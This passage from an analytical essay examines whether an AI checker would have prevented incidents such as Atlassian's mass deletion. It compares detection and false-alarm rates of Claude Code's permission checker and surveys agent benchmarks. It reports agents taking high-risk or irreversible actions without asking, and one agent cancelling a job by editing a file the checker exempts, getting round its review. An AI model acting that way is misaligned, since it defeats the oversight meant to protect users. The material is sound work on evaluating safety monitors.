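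The original command would also settle a discrepancy between Atlassian's accounts. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* quotes an earlier explanation by Sri Viswanath, Atlassian's chief technology officer, that the script could either mark sites for recoverable deletion or delete them permanently. He wrote that the team had run it in the wrong mode as well as with the wrong list. The later review doesn't repeat this. If the command contained a setting for permanent deletion, a checker would have had a second reason to stop, and a replay without that setting would make the problem too hard to spot.

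The most useful control would be the instruction the team meant to send, with the same script, ticket and number of entries but the correct app identifiers. Nobody sent it, so the reviewers would have to write it, much as Jin and Chen paired each faulty program with a correct one. If a checker flags both versions, it is reacting to something they share, such as the word "delete" or the length of the list. If it flags only the version with the site identifiers, it has probably noticed the mistake.

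Atlassian's records could supply other controls:

- the successful run on 30 sites
- earlier jobs that removed apps from many sites at once
- site deletions that Atlassian or its customers intended, including any large batches
- a random sample of other maintenance jobs.

The hardest problem here is that the model may remember the incident. Current models finished training long after Atlassian published its review, so a reviewer should assume that they know the story. Removing the date and changing the names and numbers would help, but the disguised case must still have an interface that accepts two kinds of identifier and a list of the wrong kind, which is the most memorable part of the story. The paired order would reveal a model that objects to anything resembling the incident, but not one that remembers the lesson, checks the type of each identifier because of it, and answers correctly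 on both versions. The result for the fatal order would therefore be an upper limit on how well the same checker could do with an unfamiliar mistake.

Atlassian could reduce this problem by planting new mistakes in copies of a few hundred old maintenance jobs. Each copy would contain the wrong kind of identifier, and the checker would review both the copy and the original. The copies would give a hit rate based on hundreds of cases instead of one, and the originals would give a false-alarm rate. Since the jobs would involve different products and purposes, few of them would closely resemble the published story. The hit rate would apply only to mix-ups between identifiers, which Atlassian would be testing for because one had already happened.

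None of these replays could show that Atlassian should have had such a checker in April 2022, because today's models didn't exist then. They could help Atlassian decide whether to install one now. They might also show that preventing this particular mistake doesn't require a language model. The interface could already tell whether each identifier belonged to a site or an app, so it could have required the script to specify which type to delete and refused any request that didn't match.

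## From a flag to a prevented loss, and how to write the finding

Suppose a checker holds the order for 400 databases in 18 of 20 runs of a fair replay. A detection rate applies only to cases like the ones that produced it, so the panel can't conclude that the checker catches 90% of mistakes. Nor can it conclude that the checker would have saved the customers' records, because several things have to happen between a flag and a prevented loss.

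### One checker, very different detection rates

Tests of the automatic checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how much the choice of cases matters. Anthropic tested it on planted commands, real cases of overreaching and invented attempts to leak data. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

| Cases | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
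|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 89% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 94.3% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 everyday actions |
| Actions taken in response to ambiguous requests | 19% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The planted commands were meant to be unmistakable. They suit a study of whether people read what they approve, but they don't show how the checker handles a mistake that looks like normal work.

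The 52 real actions are closer to normal work, but they are also a selected group. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreaching that nobody noticed. With only 52 cases, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. For example, a user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that held other jobs with very similar names. A fixed rule determined which jobs the request covered. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 142 affected something outside the request.

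Of the 253 changes, 93 never went through the checker because they were edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic exempts such edits on the grounds that programmers can review them later. But when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent sometimes cancelled the job by editing the file that listed the jobs.

Among the 160 changes the checker did examine, it blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so a block was no evidence that a change was unsafe. The agent often retried blocked commands, which inflated the false alarm count, but the result is still far from Anthropic's figures, in which the checker was about 200 times as likely to block an overreaching action as an everyday one.

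Both results can be right. Most everyday actions look nothing like overreaching, so a checker can pass them easily. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so all their safe actions resembled forbidden ones. They warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's 17%. They also tested a single model in April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the checker since then. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the checker with invented cases, Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

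Ji and colleagues also found that the checker missed 94.4% of unsafe changes when the request named a single target, but 77.6% when it covered a wide selection. Part of that gap comes from the mix of tasks, but it is consistent with a checker that reacts more to the number of targets than to whether they are the right ones. If such a checker held the order to delete 400 databases, it might also have held a correct order to delete 400.

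The labels behind these rates are uncertain too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 proposed actions in office tasks were authorised. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, and 28 of the actions got no clear majority. For the other 78, the majority matched the benchmark's label in 72 cases. So people can mostly agree on what an instruction permits when they are willing to give a definite answer, but about a quarter of these actions had no agreed answer to score a checker against.

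Researchers often choose hard cases on purpose, which makes a checker or an agent look worse than it would in ordinary use. For *Just Do It!?* (2025), Shayegani, Hines and colleagues refined 90 computer tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably misled agents. Nine models, all now old, pursued an unsafe, ambiguous or contradictory goal in 80.8% of cases. The agent in *HEPLocalAgent 1.0* (2026), which sets up particle-physics simulations, stopped only 39 of 96 faulty requests, but according to the paper these were chosen to be difficult.

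A review should therefore quote the rate from the cases that most resemble its own. The order for 400 databases specified a permitted kind of action on the wrong targets. It resembles the ambiguous requests much more than the planted commands, so the 89% is the wrong figure to use, even though it would best support a panel that wants to say an AI would have noticed.

### When the operator asks for the wrong thing

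None of these rates quite fits the deletion, because Claude Code's checker tests whether the user authorised an action, and the operator who pasted in the wrong list did authorise deleting those 400 databases.

Anthropic designed the checker to defer to the user. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic also tried a version that received only the commands, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. *Ajar* (2026), which tested several such defences, found that the checker allowed every test call when the instruction came from the user. Anthropic does want the checker to refuse some actions even on request, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but deleting one's own databases is an ordinary request.

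To stop an operator's explicit mistake, a checker has to doubt a clear instruction from someone entitled to give it. Several recent studies have tested whether AI agents do this, and for most of 2026 the results were poor. In *Drift-Bench*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted faults in users' instructions. When an instruction rested on a false assumption or lacked a critical value, agents took a high-risk action without asking in more than 70% of cases.

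*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairer design, similar to a replay with a matched control. The two tasks in each of its 263 pairs differ in one detail, so that the agent should act on one and hold back on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. They were no more careful when the action would change something than when the user only wanted a report.

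The newest models do much better if something they can see contradicts the instruction. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as cancelling "the" reservation for a named customer. In some versions two reservations matched the name, and the study varied how much of this the search revealed. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead, for 36 earlier models and for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

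| What existed and what the search showed | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two reservations, one shown with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two reservations, one shown with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two reservations, one shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two reservations, both shown | 20% | 0% |

When the search result gave a count of two reservations, the newest models always looked up the other one and then never cancelled. When it gave no sign of a second reservation, they cancelled almost every time. The models were not to blame for that, because the result looked exactly like a complete list with one reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in general, if nothing an agent may read differs between two situations, it must act equally often in both until it asks a question. For the same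 reason, no checker at Atlassian's deletion interface could have distinguished a mistaken request from an identical intended one.

Their experiments also support asking operators to write down what they believe. In another set of tasks, the user asked to delete a record such as a folder, and the system showed that the folder still contained one item. Among the 27 earlier models that reliably acted on valid requests, 67% of runs went ahead with the deletion when the user said nothing about the contents. Only 28% did when the user wrote that the folder was empty, because the models could then check that statement.

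Not every kind of statement helped. When users added that there was only one matching reservation, earlier models became more willing to act, even though the count was two. A ticket that reads "retire old test copies" makes a claim about the listed databases, so it could help a checker that can look up what those databases are. Without that lookup, the phrase only makes the order sound more reasonable.

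### The links between a flag and a prevented loss

"An AI would have prevented it" combines four claims about the order for 400 databases. The probabilities below are assumptions, and each is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

| Claim | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| The checker could find out which databases held live records | 0.7 |
| It flagged the order | 0.9 |
| The flag reached somebody who could stop the deletion in time | 0.8 |
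| That person reconsidered and stopped it | 0.5 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.25. The checker therefore saves the databases only about one time in four, even though it performs its own task very well.

A checker that flagged the order every time it had the facts would raise the chance of preventing the loss from 25% to only 28%. If the person who received the flag reconsidered nine times in ten instead of five, the chance would be 45%. A hard block would raise it to 63%, because nobody would need to receive the flag or reconsider, but it would also stop every intended order that the checker wrongly flagged.

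Each claim has failed in practice. In the hidden reservation case, the deciding fact was not available. Models also fail to flag facts they have seen. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the reason to stop emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had already received that reason in a result. Some agents did the irreversible part before pointing out the problem, for example cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

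The last two links failed at Citigroup, where the desk that received the alerts did not pass them on and the trader clicked "OK" at the final confirmation.

The last probability is the hardest to estimate. The 13.6% refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is too low an estimate, because those testers saw an ordinary permission request with nothing to mark it as suspicious. A warning such as "these 400 databases belong to paying customers" should lead to more refusals than "400 databases selected, continue?". How many more depends on the person, the wording and the number of earlier false alarms, so a panel would have to test the warning with its own staff.

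Multiplying rates from separate studies can also mislead, because several failures may share a cause. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check. The testers refused 137 of the 937 planted commands that the checker blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%), perhaps because some commands looked more innocent than others. A company that relies on staff to catch what its checker misses should expect them to catch a smaller share than their average rate suggests.

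A flag can also prevent part of a loss. Atlassian's script deleted 883 sites over 23 minutes, and the first customer complained after eight minutes. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then. Someone who understood the complaint and stopped the script at once would have saved the other two thirds. A finding that a warning "came too late" should therefore state when it came and how much could still have been saved.

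In Anthropic's study of flagged Claude Code sessions, 2.4% of those using the checker involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those using manual approval. These figures cover the whole chain from flag to outcome. They are more useful than a block rate because they measure harm that happened rather than warnings that somebody could have heeded. But users chose which mode to work in, so those who let the checker decide may have been doing safer work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

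### What happened when a retrospective result met a trial

Breast cancer screening is one of the few fields in which researchers have both tested an AI on past mistakes and run a large randomised trial. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after the woman's last mammogram was judged clear. Some were visible on that mammogram, and others had not yet developed enough to be seen.

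Lång and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, gave an AI system the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who later had an interval cancer. The AI gave 143 of the women (33%) its highest risk score. Two radiologists then re-examined the images and saw at least slight signs of cancer in 96 of those 143. In 83 of the 96, the AI had also marked the right place. The share of women flagged therefore fell from 33% to 19% when the researchers counted only flags that marked the actual cancer.

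Even the 19% figure was for an AI threshold that would call back about 10% of all women screened. With 4% called back, the figure fell to 11%, and with 1% it fell to 5%. The radiologists also knew that every woman in the set had developed cancer, which could have made slight signs easier to see.

The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. Its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with ordinary screening, a reduction of 12%. The trial established that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse by this measure and required far less work from radiologists. However, the uncertainty ranged from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial did not establish that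 AI support reduced interval cancers.

The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that 19% shrank to 12% in practice. Lång and colleagues calculated what share of known misses an AI might have caught, assuming that a correct flag would lead to a diagnosis. The trial compared two complete ways of working, and radiologists could ignore the AI or be influenced by it. A 19% reduction is also well within the trial's range of uncertainty, so the trial doesn't refute the earlier estimate.

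The selection of cases makes an even bigger difference. The retrospective study used only mammograms that human readers had passed, so it could reveal cancers that the AI would catch and the readers had missed, but not the reverse. In the trial, only one radiologist read the images of most women in the AI group. If the AI gave a low score to a cancer that a second radiologist would have spotted, the miss counted in the results. An incident review that replays only disasters has the same limitation as the retrospective study. It can find mistakes that people missed and a model would have caught, but not mistakes that people regularly catch and the model would let through.

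A company can get closer to a trial by running the checker silently on live instructions for a few months. The checker records its flags before anybody knows the outcomes, and the company later compares them with the mistakes that came to light, including those that staff caught. This measures which mistakes the checker flags, but not whether a flag changes what people do.

To measure that, the company would have to act on the flags for only a random subset of instructions. Such a trial is slow when mistakes are rare. If a company makes 20 mistakes a year and applies the check to half of its instructions, it would need nearly five years to have an 80% chance of detecting that the check halves the number of mistakes that get through. Most companies will not wait that long, so their claims about prevention will still rest partly on assumptions, which they should write down.

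### The argument over "should have"

Even a panel with good figures has to decide how to phrase its conclusion. Panels usually write "the operator should have checked the list" or "a second reviewer would have caught it". Both are counterfactuals, statements about something that did not happen.

Dekker objects that statements like "the operator should have checked the list" take the place of an explanation. They describe an imaginary operator in a different sequence of events and don't explain why the real one acted as they did. They also give the investigator a false sense of having found the cause. Almost any accident could have been avoided by a different action at any of dozens of points, and knowing the outcome determines which of them stands out.

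Regulators and courts need counterfactuals. A claimant who sues for negligence usually has to show that the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. A regulator that fines a bank for a missing control has to explain what difference the control would have made, or the bank can fairly answer that it would have made none. Explanations contain counterfactuals too. Saying that the missing price feed contributed to the Citigroup trader's mistake means that the mistake would have been less likely if the feed had worked.

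Dekker accepts that such statements can help in designing precautions, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dekker's case is stronger for statements about people. "Should have" mixes a prediction (a different action would have avoided the loss) with a judgement (it was reasonable to expect that action beforehand). People often treat evidence for the prediction as evidence for the judgement. A report can avoid this by stating the two in separate sentences, each with its own evidence.

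Predictions also differ in how much evidence they need. "A $4 billion cap on the value of a basket would have stopped this one" needs almost none, because the basket was worth $444 billion and the software would have blocked it every time. Even a cap a hundred times higher would have worked.

Firms can make more counterfactuals this simple by calculating limits before an order goes out. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined AI agents that trade options, contracts on which some positions can lose an unlimited amount. Only 4 of the 22 systems that could place orders calculated and enforced a maximum loss first. The paper recommends that the broker calculate the worst case for every order and ask for confirmation through a channel that the agent doesn't control. After a loss, anyone could then compare the order's worst case with the limit to see whether the limit would have stopped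 it.

"A language model would have questioned this order" is a different kind of claim. It has no clear meaning until somebody says which model, in what position, with what information, how often it flagged the order and how often it flagged similar orders that were intended. In the deletion case, a panel could rewrite its findings as follows, using invented results:

| First draft | Revised |
|---|---|
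| The order was obviously wrong. | Operators placed orders of this size about once a month, and at least 57 of 60 were intended. |
| An AI would have caught it. | The checker held the order in 18 of 20 runs. It also held 9 of the 57 similar orders that were intended. |
| A check would have prevented the loss. | We estimate a 25% chance that a flag would have saved the databases, assuming that half of operators would reconsider. |
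| The operator should have checked the list. | The screen showed 400 identifiers but not which service each belonged to. Looking them up by hand would have taken about three hours. |

The revised sentences are longer and less satisfying, but unlike "obviously", they contain numbers that a reader can dispute by producing better ones.

### Grading how visible the mistake was

A report still needs a short answer for people who read only its first page. Four grades cover most cases, as long as each grade applies to a particular checker or person at a particular moment.

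| Finding | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Plain to any check | The information as it appeared at the time, a count showing that intended instructions hardly ever looked like this, and a simple rule that gives the same answer over a wide range of limits |
| Detectable at a tolerable false-alarm cost | A named checker, its hit rate on many mistakes of this type, its false-alarm rates on everyday instructions and look-alike controls, the base rate, and the costs of a question and of a mistake |
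| Detectable only with context the system lacked | The original input without the deciding fact, a record of who held that fact at the time, and replays with and without it |
| Apparent only afterwards | A documented search of everything the organisation knew at the time, and blind readers who can't tell the instruction from the controls |

The Citigroup basket was obviously anomalous at the final confirmation but not at the trader's first check, so a single grade for the whole incident would be wrong about one of these moments.

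For the deletion, the invented results point towards "detectable at a tolerable false-alarm cost". The checker held 9 of the 57 intended orders, but these arrived over five years, so the company would have had to answer fewer than two needless questions a year. The hit rate of 18 runs out of 20 needs more work because it comes from a single order. The panel could put wrong lists into copies of the 57 intended orders. If the checker held 40 of the altered copies, its hit rate for this kind of mistake would be about 70%, and the finding should use that figure.

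The grade would change if the checker had flagged the order only because somebody added the register entry for "px7" to the file. The mistake would then have been detectable only with context that the system lacked. The Atlassian case gets the same grade, because the deletion interface had no information about the job's purpose.

"Apparent only afterwards" is the hardest grade to prove, because the panel must show that nothing in the company's records at the time revealed the problem. Suppose the list had matched an approved plan, the register had described all 400 databases as test copies, and the only sign of live customers had been in the customers' own records. Readers given every document the company held would then have approved the order. A panel that has searched only the ticket and the logs can't justify this grade, however innocent the order looks. If the logs have expired, the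 finding should be that nobody can tell whether the problem was apparent beforehand.

The grades describe how visible a mistake was, not whether anybody was negligent. Negligence depends on how much care people could reasonably have been expected to take. Someone may have a good excuse for missing a mistake that was plain on the screen, such as a warning box that appeared all the time for trivial reasons. The fault may then lie with whoever ignored complaints about the box.

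A lack of context also doesn't excuse the organisation that failed to supply it. If connecting the checker to the customer register would have taken an afternoon, and the company knew that operators pasted in lists by hand, a court might well find that the company should have connected them. That finding would rest on evidence about the company's earlier decisions, such as what it knew about past mix-ups and what the connection would have cost, and very little on the order itself.

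The middle case is the most open to argument, because "tolerable" depends on how one weighs false alarms against losses. Reviewers should set the threshold using what the company knew before the incident, including the size of the losses it could have foreseen. Otherwise the actual loss will make almost any number of false alarms look worth tolerating.

A mistake that became apparent only afterwards can still expose carelessness. A company that lets operators delete hundreds of databases at once knows that some mistakes will get past every check. If it kept no backups, it was careless about such mistakes in general, whether or not anyone could have recognised this one.
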